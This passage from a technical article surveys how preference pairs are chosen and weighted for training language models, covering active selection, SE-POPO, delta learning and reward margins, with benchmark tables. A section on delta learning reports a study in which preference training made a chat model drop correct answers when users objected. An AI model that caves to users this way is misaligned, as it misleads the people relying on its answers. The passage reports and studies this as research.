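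The most reliable rater is not always the most informative. For a given pair, the information peaks when the rater's reliability multiplied by the gap between the answers is about 2.4. Suppose the gap is 4.8. A rater with a reliability of 1 picks the better answer more than 99 percent of the time. A rater with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 92 percent of the time, but their label carries more than twice as much information about the weights, because the occasional mistake shows how large the gap is. This works only if careless raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. A rater who clicks at random at a fixed rate only adds noise.

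Liu and colleagues tested joint selection on PRISM, the source of the Ramaphosa example. They turned its human scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated each group's reliability on each topic. Each method could use 5,000 labels to train a reward model on features from Gemma-7b-it. The researchers then used the reward model to choose one of the two to four stored answers to each question, and averaged the human scores of the chosen answers.

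| What the method selects | Mean score, batches of 50 | Mean score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs and raters | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Raters only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Pairs only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Pairs only, without the p(1 − p) factor | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

On PRISM, choosing both pairs and raters gave the best result, but choosing pairs alone did slightly worse than choosing at random. Most of the benefit with real people in this study came from choosing whom to ask. Choosing pairs alone had done well in a simulation that satisfied the theory's assumptions. After 1,000 simulated labels, the average error in the weights was 3.30 with random choice, 1.84 when choosing pairs without the p(1 − p) factor, 1.48 when choosing pairs with it, and 1.25 when choosing pairs and raters together. The p(1 − p) factor helped in the simulation but didn't visibly improve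 results on PRISM.

### Why a weak opponent makes learning slow

The methods described so far choose from a fixed pool of answers. In online training, the policy keeps generating new answers as it improves, so developers must also decide where the other answer in each pair comes from. Several published methods draw it from the reference model.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, explain why this teaches little. Because the logistic curve flattens near certainty, a small error in the estimated win rate can become a large error in reward:

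error in reward ≈ error in win rate / p(1 − p).

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the win rate corresponds to a reward error of 0.004 when two answers tie, 0.1 when their rewards differ by 4.6, and 1 when they differ by 6.9. The reward error produced by a given win-rate error grows exponentially with the reward gap. The guarantees for earlier online algorithms therefore required a number of labels that grows exponentially with R_max, the largest possible reward gap between two answers. This matters most for questions with a single correct solution, where one answer can beat another almost every time. The paper that introduced XPO, one of those algorithms, had suggested that the exponential growth might be unavoidable.

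A weak reference model produces these large gaps. Once the policy has improved a little, its mediocre answers beat the reference model's almost as often as its excellent ones do.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a policy against an opponent that stays fixed for an interval. The first opponent is the reference model, and each later one is the policy trained in the previous interval. A bonus in training favours policies that might beat the current opponent more often, whereas earlier algorithms favoured policies that might earn a high reward.

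Each interval brings a fixed amount of progress even when the opponent is poor. Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt would beat the opponent nearly 100 percent of the time. The guarantee for one interval is that the trained policy's win rate comes close to the best policy's. Even if it reaches only 75 percent, its answers are about 1.1 units of reward better than the opponent's. After roughly R_max intervals, the opponent is good enough that the policy no longer beats it by a large gap. Chen and colleagues proved that the policy's shortfall in reward is then at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win rate, so the multiplier is no longer exponential.

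The total number of labels is then proportional, apart from logarithmic terms, to

d · R_max⁷ / ε²,

where *d* is the number of features and ε is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. Doubling the range multiplies this cost by 128. With exponential growth, going from a range of 10 to 20 would multiply it by about 22,000. But a seventh power is also large. Leaving constants aside, R_max⁷ exceeds e^R_max until the range passes 21, which corresponds to odds of more than a billion to one. The theorem answers the question of whether exponential growth is unavoidable. It doesn't tell a developer how many labels to buy.

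The experiments show modest gains. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, with a reward model as the labeller. They compared SE-POPO with XPO and with iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on fresh answers without an exploration bonus.

| | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 8.28 |
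| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 8.39 |

SE-POPO led on all three measures, but it beat iterative DPO by less than one point on the held-out prompts, where the labeller was the same as in training. Its answers on AlpacaEval were also about 4 percent longer than iterative DPO's.

A separate experiment with iterative DPO isolated the choice of opponent. In one run, the researchers drew both answers from the current policy, and in another, they drew one of the two from the original model. After two rounds, the policies beat the original model almost equally often, 87.0 and 86.8 percent of the time. After three, the policy trained only on its own answers won 91.2 percent of the time, and the other won 89.4 percent. Between the second and third rounds, the distribution of rewards shifted clearly when both answers came from the current policy but hardly moved when one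 came from the original model. Once the policy had learned to beat the original model, it had little more to learn from comparisons with it.

### Choosing pairs before any labels exist

Working in rounds is awkward when people supply the labels, because developers often hire annotators for one large batch. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma asked which pairs to send annotators before any labels exist. Their goal was the best policy after DPO training, rather than the precise weights sought in D-optimal design.

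Their criterion combines two matrices. One, Σ, is the average outer product for the chosen pairs, and it is large in directions where the paired answers differ. The other, I, measures how strongly a small change in each direction of the model's parameters would alter the policy's answers. The developer chooses pairs to minimise

trace(I · Σ⁻¹).

The inverse of Σ measures how uncertain each direction remains, and multiplying by I weights that uncertainty by its effect on the policy. Uncertainty about a direction therefore matters little if the direction hardly affects the policy's output, whereas D-optimality gives every direction equal importance. Han and colleagues proved that this trace divided by *n* governs the policy's expected shortfall after *n* labels. It appears in both the upper bound on DPO's error and the lower bound on the error of any method. The exact matrices depend on the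 optimal policy, which isn't known in advance, but Han and colleagues showed that using the reference policy instead works well if the two are close.

This criterion omits the factor p(1 − p). The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, which keeps p(1 − p) from falling below some minimum, and replaces the factor with constants. The criterion therefore favours pairs whose answers differ, whether or not they are close in quality. If two pairs have the same feature difference but quality gaps of 0 and 4.6, it rates them equally, though a label on the first carries 25 times as much information. The constant in the upper limit grows with the inverse square of the minimum of p(1 − p), so it still grows exponentially with the reward range. Guo and colleagues left out the same factor in 2019 by treating the logistic model as approximately linear. Liu and colleagues object that such designs cannot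 be guaranteed optimal.

The omission may matter little when answers have similar quality. One of Han and colleagues' simulations used rewards that were close together, which keeps p(1 − p) near 0.25 for every pair. In that simulation, their design did nearly as well as one built with knowledge of the optimal policy. Sampling pairs from the reference policy did badly and barely improved with more labels, because the pairs concentrated on a few likely answers.

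A second simulation used 200 prompts, with 16 answers to each, and 12 features. The remaining shortfall was 4 to 44 percent smaller than with Dope, an earlier optimal-design method for learning rankings, and 58 to 61 percent smaller than with ActiveDPO restricted to a single batch. Both simulations followed the theory's assumptions.

Han and colleagues also ran two tests with language models:

- On film reviews from IMDb, they trained GPT-2-large with only 175 comparisons. In one version they chose which of 1,000 prompts to label, and in the other they chose which two of eight answers to compare for each of 175 prompts. In both, their design earned more reward for the same drift from the reference model than an arbitrary choice of pairs.
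- On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, they trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 50 or 60 percent of a pool of 160,800 pairs. GPT-4.1, as judge, preferred the answers of the model trained on the selected pairs more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size.

Both models are very small by current standards, and both tests compared selected pairs only with arbitrary ones. The tests show that selecting pairs can beat not selecting them in real DPO training. It remains an open question whether the trace criterion beats a simpler rule in that setting.

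### When labels are wrong and features change

The usual objection to these methods is that their theory assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and features stay fixed. Real raters also make mistakes that the model doesn't account for, and a rule that selects pairs with uncertain verdicts may select the ones people judge least accurately. Some experiments have found that difficult pairs do harm.

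Random rater errors strengthen the case for choosing pairs with moderate gaps. Suppose raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, and the developer's model allows for this. In the calculation for one feature, the most informative gap then falls from 2.4 to about 2.0, where the better answer wins 84 percent of the time. Very clear pairs lose much more of their value, because a rare vote for the worse answer is now probably a mistake. A pair with a gap of 4.6 drops from 48 percent of the peak value to 11 percent. A consistent bias shared by all raters is more serious, since no choice of pairs can average it away.

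Supporters can also answer part of the objection about features. Shen and colleagues retrained their whole reward model after every batch, so the features used for selection kept changing, but D-optimality still did best. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues where the features depended on the unknown weights, selecting pairs and raters jointly gave an average error of 0.61, compared with 1.57 for random selection. For a full neural network, they propose replacing the feature difference with the gradient of the predicted gap, which measures how the gap changes with each parameter. In their 2026 survey for statisticians, they acknowledge that researchers have not fully studied how good such local approximations are.

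Features that miss the important difference are a harder problem. Xie and colleagues' two programs are nearly identical, but one has a logical error. Optimal design would rate the pair as uninformative because its *z* would be small, even though the label would correct a real weakness in the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a well-trained representation.

Selection may add little when the pool is already good. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice in online DPO with a two-stage rule, giving both the same budget. The rule first looked for prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then filtered pairs by their reward gap. Random choice was hard to beat with modern models. The broad peak in the one-feature calculation may explain why. If the current policy writes varied answers and most pairs have win rates between 80 and 97 percent, a random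 pair already gives most of the information that the best pair would. Selection helps much more when the pool is full of near-duplicates or of pairs in which a weak answer was bound to lose.

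## The case for training on clear differences

Active selection favours pairs whose verdicts are uncertain enough to be informative, but other researchers recommend training on pairs with a clear winner and leaving out the close ones. They care more about moving the model in the right direction than about measuring how much better one answer is. Labels on clear pairs are more often right, and the difference between the answers makes it obvious what to improve. Close pairs also seem to destabilise DPO, which can leave the model less likely to give the better answer.

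### Clear pairs have fewer wrong labels

In close pairs, many labels favour the worse answer and cancel out correct ones. At the start of DPO, a pair whose better answer wins 95 percent of the time pushes the model toward that answer nine times as strongly, on average, as a pair whose better answer wins 55 percent of the time. A model can still learn from close pairs, but it has to average out many more wrong labels.

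The share of wrong labels depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, calculated it for answers whose rewards follow a normal distribution. If the quality gap between two random answers has a standard deviation of 1, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the better answer 67 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2, they do so 78 percent of the time. (The paper gives these figures for the spread of the rewards themselves, but its formula yields them for the spread of the gap.)

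A developer can widen the reward gaps by comparing answers to different prompts. Each gap then reflects the difference between the prompts' average rewards as well as the variation among answers to the same prompt. If those averages vary as much as the answers to a single prompt do, the standard deviation of the gap rises from 1 to 1.4, and the share of correct labels rises from 67 to 73 percent.

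Sun and colleagues proved more generally that comparisons across prompts produce labels at least as accurate, on average, as those within a single prompt, under two conditions. The rewards for each prompt must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and raters must become more accurate as the gap in reward grows, but at a diminishing rate.

The researchers tested the idea with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, using a reward model with added noise as the rater. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking a good answer out of 500 than those trained on ordinary comparisons. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. Ordinary comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model when each pair consisted of the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Comparing across prompts made little difference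 when the best of ten was paired with the worst. The difference in quality between randomly drawn answers was about as small as between the middle-ranked ones, so the problem may be common.

People would probably find these comparisons harder than the simulated rater did, because they would have to judge whether a good recipe beats a mediocre proof. Part of the wider gap also comes from one prompt tending to get better answers than the other, which doesn't help a model choose between answers to the same prompt. Standard DPO can't use such pairs, because the term in its reward that depends only on the prompt no longer cancels. In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also advise comparing answers that are relatively close in reward, because their bound on the error in a reward gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator.

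### When both answers become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less probable, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. Suppose training halves the chosen answer's probability and cuts the rejected answer's to a tenth. The log-ratios are then −0.7 and −2.3, a difference of 1.6. The loss is the same as if the chosen answer had become five times as likely and the rejected one had not changed. But the policy is now less likely to give either answer, and the lost probability has moved to other responses.

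Answers with similar wording, such as the two in the story-game example, seem especially prone to it. The network uses the same parameters for both, so a step that makes the rejected answer less likely can easily make the chosen one less likely too. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that nearly identical answers also make the gradients unstable.

However, Pang and colleagues' own results make it doubtful that displacement is the main reason closely rated pairs train badly. In UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs that language models had scored, pairs with small rating gaps tended to contain answers that were further apart in an embedding model's representation. They attributed this to the limits of the embedding model.

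Four existing remedies for displacement all did worse than plain DPO on Llama 3 8B. One of them, DPOP, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer's probability falls below its starting value. The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares their answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After adjustment for length, plain DPO won 9.4 percent of the time, and the four remedies won between 4.3 and 8.1 percent. If displacement were the main problem, at least one remedy should have helped, unless they were poorly tuned.

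### Leaving out what a model cannot learn

A pair can be too hard for a model even when its label is correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a filter called Selective DPO to remove such pairs. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured each model's loss on the other half. They did this three times, so each pair had three losses from models that had never trained on it. They treated pairs with a high average loss as difficult and trained a fresh model only on the easier ones.

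This measure of difficulty is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each on ten random subsets of the data. The models learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly in much the same order. For each model, a pair's average loss correlated at 0.92 or 0.93 with the training step after which the model always ranked that pair correctly.

Keeping only the easier half of UltraFeedback gave large gains on two benchmarks that use a language model as judge:

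| | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |

The benefit came from dropping the hard pairs. Presenting the remaining pairs in order of difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them.

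Larger models could use more of the hard pairs. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. (The paper's introduction gives the middle size as 8 billion.) Curves fitted to ten runs per model put the best share of the data to keep at 64 percent for the smallest model, 71 percent for the middle one and 81 percent for the largest. If the trend continues, there would be little reason to drop any pair for being too difficult when training a much larger model.

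Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs aren't simply mislabelled, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40 percent didn't help. That shows only that most of those labels were right. If a quarter were wrong, reversing them all would correct that quarter but make the other three quarters wrong. Some of the hardest pairs are clearly mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for punctuation to be added to a line about a ferry trip along the Inside Passage. The rejected answer did this, while the chosen one added a long description of the route. Pairs near the cut-off had correct labels but required more skill, such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino.

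The filter removes useful examples along with errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B scored 30 percent after plain DPO and 14 percent after training on the easier half. Keeping 60 percent of the data instead of half brought the score back to 29 percent. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to both the loss of mathematical examples and a conversational style that broke the required answer format. The Qwen and Gemma models lost little or nothing on this test.

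### Imitating the better answer in a close pair

Pang and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by the gap between the two answers' scores. They divided UltraFeedback into three groups, from large gaps to small, and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The results on AlpacaEval fell as the gaps shrank. In a separate test, they trained on 2,000 pairs whose answers had the same score, and the model's length-adjusted win rate fell from 3.7 percent to below 3 percent.

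When two answers are rated almost equally, the chosen one may still be good. Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, first applies DPO to the pairs with a rated gap of at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps. For the remaining 7,387 pairs, it drops the rejected answer and trains the model to imitate the chosen one. Imitation avoids displacement because it directly raises the chosen answer's probability.

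| | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.4% | 14.4% | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 16.8% | 36.7% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Arena-Hard, two win rates | 20.4% and 31.2% | 16.6% and 26.3% | 10.0% and 15.0% | 10.2% and 20.5% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 |

MixDPO did better than plain DPO on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, but the Llama model did worse with MixDPO on Arena-Hard. Imitating the close pairs instead of dropping them mainly improved the length-adjusted score.

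The method is also sensitive to the cut-off. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 1.5, MixDPO treated about half the dataset as close pairs and used them for imitation. The Llama model's unadjusted win rate fell from 36.7 to 2.6 percent, below the 10.2 percent it had before any preference training. The recovered value therefore comes from about a tenth of the data.

These gains depend heavily on the judge. Both teams took their plain DPO baseline from the same earlier project, but Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 9.4 percent instead of 18.2. On that measure, Selective DPO no longer beat plain DPO in their comparison, scoring 8.9 percent to plain DPO's 9.4. Without the adjustment, it was well ahead, at 30.4 percent to 16.8. Longer answers probably explain part of its advantage, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that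 their method favours longer answers.

### Learning from two weak models

If a clear difference is what matters, the chosen answer need not be very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with a simple feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer answers with three sections over answers with two raised the average to 81, even though both answers in every pair had fewer sections than the model already wrote on average.

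The result also shows the risk of leaving out the size of the difference. The pairs ranked three sections above two but set no limit on the number of sections, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

Geng and colleagues then tested the idea on general ability. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had finished imitation training but not preference training. The developers of Tülu 3 had made its preference data with much stronger models and had GPT-4o score the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from a smaller one. In the best version, the chosen answers came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, which was about as capable as the model being trained.

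| Data used for DPO | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

This evidence is stronger than a win rate from a single judge, because most of the benchmarks test mathematics, knowledge, coding or instruction following. Imitation could not have produced the same gains, since in Geng and colleagues' tests, imitating another model's answers helped only when that model was stronger than the one being trained.

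### How large the difference has to be

Geng and colleagues tested how much the gap in quality matters by making 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored a sample of 10,000 answers from each model on a five-point scale. Training results improved as the average gap in scores widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

The plateau is a reason to set a minimum gap, but not to seek the largest one. Even on the plateau, the winners were far from certain. In the dataset that reached 63.4, GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in 80.5 percent of pairs. If that figure were the win rate of a typical pair, it would fall at the lower end of the range preferred in optimal design. The good results therefore show that a moderate average difference was enough and that wider ones did little harm, not that one-sided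 comparisons are the best training data.

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Their chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the models with 32 or 14 billion. In both cases, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell together. Geng and colleagues suspect that this displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. If so, the quality of the rejected answer matters as well as the gap between the two answers, and a developer could avoid the problem by choosing a weaker rejected answer.

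### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved that the idea can work in logistic regression, where a model sorts inputs into two classes with a weighted sum of features. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the correct ones. For each input, one teacher supplies the chosen label and a less accurate teacher supplies the rejected label. If the teachers agree, the two pushes on the student cancel. If they disagree, the student moves toward the better teacher's label. Averaged over many inputs, the student's weights move in the direction

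θ_c − θ_r,

where θ_c and θ_r are the weights of the better and worse teacher, scaled to length one.

Let α be the cosine of a model's angle with the correct weights, so that a perfect model has an α of 1 and a model that guesses has 0. The part of each step that points toward the correct weights is α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the chosen labels come from the better teacher, even if the student is better than both. The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. Training can improve the student if

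(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap,

where α_0 belongs to the student and the overlap measures how far the step's errors point the same way as the student's own. In a model with many weights, errors drawn at random barely overlap, so the condition usually holds. Geng and colleagues give the example of an 80 percent accurate student with teachers that are 70 and 60 percent accurate. With more than 2,000 weights, at least 90 percent of such pairs of teachers can improve the student.

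The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. In this example, if none of the errors overlap, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2 percent. If training continues, the teachers' errors build up and accuracy falls toward 57 percent, below that of either teacher. The theorem explains why the direction can be right when both teachers are weak, but not why a language model gained six points. It also assumes random errors, whereas two models from the same family may share biases that push the student the same way in every pair.

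### What else differs between a strong and a weak model

Developers soon put delta learning to use. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further training the Olmo 3 reasoning model to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning made it worse, but pairing the same answers with even poorer ones gave a useful signal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model contained 125,000 of the pairs mentioned earlier, which prefer Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 models with GPT-4.1 as judge, and 10,000 were longer conversations.

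Blank and colleagues found that training on this data also made the chat model more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected. On factual questions that it could answer correctly, the model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent afterwards. When it was trained on only the pairs from the two Qwen models, the rate was 35 percent. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

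The larger Qwen model gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Almost none of the training pairs show a user correcting a fact, and Blank and colleagues found none in which the model wrongly backs down. The tendency seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. DPO rewarded whatever distinguished the larger model from the smaller one, including this fault, which no rater would have approved.

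Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, explain how a fixed pair of models creates such shortcuts. Suppose the larger model uses a feature such as bullet points in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If 80 percent of one model's answers use bullet points and 30 percent of the other's do, bullet points alone give the right label 75 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken this shortcut. The chosen answer was longer in 82 percent of pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55 percent in a dataset made with many models and a judge. For one pair of models, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers on mathematics problems.

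The shortcuts may make training less effective. Curci and colleagues trained OLMo 2 1B on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When they used answers from a single pair of models instead, the score fell by 0.1 points on average across several such pairs. Other models with up to 8 billion parameters also did worse on single-pair data, even though they learned to predict its labels more accurately. These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained OLMo 2 7B on answers from two small Qwen models and got a slightly higher score than with its original data, 55.0 to 54.8. Whether the recipe works may depend on the model being trained or on details of the setup.

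Using more models weakens the shortcuts while keeping the clear differences. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and always took the chosen answer from a higher tier than the rejected one. This improved the average result for three of the four models they trained, compared with data from a single pair of models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8. The gains were still well below those from the original data, in which a judge had compared the answers themselves.

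## The case for building the size of the difference into the loss

A filter that keeps only clear pairs uses the size of the difference once, to decide which pairs go into training. The loss treats the remaining pairs alike, whether the chosen answer is somewhat better or vastly better. Other researchers put the size into the loss, so that when one answer is rated much higher than the other, the model has to score it higher by a larger margin. This keeps clear pairs useful for longer during training, but it teaches the model how large the differences are only if the sizes come from a reliable source.

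### What a target margin changes

The most common version subtracts a target margin *m* from the predicted gap:

loss = −log σ(predicted gap − m).

Adding a margin m changes the push toward the chosen answer from σ(−predicted gap) to σ(m − predicted gap). Suppose a model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.2 higher than the Zuma answer. Without a margin, the push is 0.10, because the model gives the rater's choice a 90 percent probability. With a margin of 3, the push is 0.69, the same as under the plain loss if the model scored the Zuma answer 0.8 higher.

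The loss keeps pushing the scores apart after the predicted gap reaches the target margin. With a margin of 3, the push is still 0.5 at a gap of 3 and falls to 0.10 only at a gap of 5.2. The loss doesn't penalise a gap for being too large, so a margin of 1 for a slightly better answer doesn't teach the model that the gap should be about 1.

Most of the margin's extra push goes to pairs the model already ranks correctly. If the model had the order wrong by 2.2, the plain push would be 0.90, and a margin of 3 would raise it only to 0.99. The plain loss therefore pushes nine times as hard on the misranked pair as on the correctly ranked one, and the margin reduces that ratio to 1.4.

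A margin that is the same for every pair adds no facts about any of them. To see this, suppose a developer could collect unlimited labels for each pair. Labels for the better answer push its predicted lead *g* up and upsets push it down, so training settles where

p σ(m − g) = (1 − p) σ(m + g).

| Chance that the better answer wins | Final gap without a margin | Final gap with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|
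| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 7.6 |

The order of the pairs stays the same, and the last column depends only on the win rate and the margin. The gaps also stop matching the Bradley–Terry probabilities. A gap of 5.1 would mean a win rate of 99.4 percent, but the true rate is 90 percent.

A margin that varies from pair to pair can add information about how much better one answer is. Suppose a rater marks the preferred answer "much better" in one pair and "slightly better" in another. The plain loss receives the same label for both pairs. Setting *m* to 3 for the first pair and 1 for the second passes the rater's grades on to the model, including any mistakes in them.

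### Margins from ratings in Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta used margins of this kind for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt, compared answers from two versions of the model, and marked their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure" (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

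The team tested the helpfulness model with no margin and with two sets of margins. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3, 0) | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
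| Large margins (3, 2, 1, 0) | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Final helpfulness model | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

The clearest pairs gained the most, 1.6 points with the large margins, while the closest pairs lost 0.2 points. The gain over all pairs was small, about half a point. The test set contained at most 14,000 comparisons, so each average has a standard error of at least 0.4 points. The differences between versions are more precise than this suggests, because every version was tested on the same pairs.

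The gain may have been modest because the plain loss already has a large gradient on misranked pairs, so a margin adds little where the model most needs correcting. Even with large margins, the reward model misranked about one in five of the "significantly better" pairs.

Touvron and colleagues nevertheless considered the improvement worthwhile because they held that accuracy on distinct answers matters most for improving the chat model, though their ablation measured only the reward model. Annotators also agreed with each other more often on pairs with distinct answers. However, the margin helped most on "significantly better" pairs, which became rarer as the chat models improved during the project, while the share of "negligibly better / unsure" pairs rose sharply.

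As a side effect, the margins also split reward scores on the test set into a high cluster and a low one, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. A policy trained on such scores may gain little reward by improving a good answer further, since both versions would fall in the high cluster. Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts in the scores and recommended work on calibrating the rewards.

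Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the reward model used the same objective as Llama 2 without the margin term, because the term helped less as the data grew. This is possibly because a reward model trained on more comparisons can infer more about the size of a difference from related pairs, so the margin adds less information.

Annotators for Llama 3 still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta used the grades to filter the data instead of building them into the loss. It trained both the reward model and DPO only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". On Llama 2's larger margin scale, these pairs would all have had a margin of 3 or 2, so the margin would have added little information. Meta also added a term to DPO, with a weight of 0.2, that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer, partly to stop that answer's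 probability from falling.

Smaller models have also gained slightly from margins. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data on a similar four-level scale. Training with margins based on those grades raised a reward model's accuracy from 64.3 to 65.6 percent on the pairs GPT-4 had graded, and from 60.8 to 61.7 percent on the dataset's test set.

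### Weighting strong preferences more heavily

A developer can also multiply the loss by the rated strength of the preference instead of subtracting it from the gap:

loss = −m log σ(predicted gap).

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced this scaled loss. They point out that it amounts to showing the model a "much better" pair three times for every time it sees a "slightly better" one. The two uses of *m* affect different stages of learning, as the push on a pair with m = 3 shows:

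| Predicted gap | Plain loss | Target margin of 3 | Loss multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.70 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Scaling the loss triples the correction when the model gets a strong preference wrong, and that correction then fades at the same rate as in the plain loss. A target margin hardly changes the correction on mistakes and keeps pushing on pairs the model has already learned. The scaled loss also doesn't require the final gap to exceed a particular number, so the developer only needs to know how important the pairs are relative to each other.

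Wang and colleagues compared the three losses on 6,766 pairs, after removing those on which annotators disagreed too much or had no clear preference overall. They trained Llama 3.1 70B starting either from the ordinary chat model or from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. In a later test with much smaller models, Xie and colleagues took *m* from the ratings in a large public collection of feedback. The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones, and its last four rows are scores on RewardBench.

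| | Plain loss | Rated margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, helpfulness | 62.5 | 62.9 to 63.0 | not tested |
| Qin and colleagues, Anthropic's test set | 60.8 | 61.7 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, from the chat model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, from the ratings model | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
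| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |

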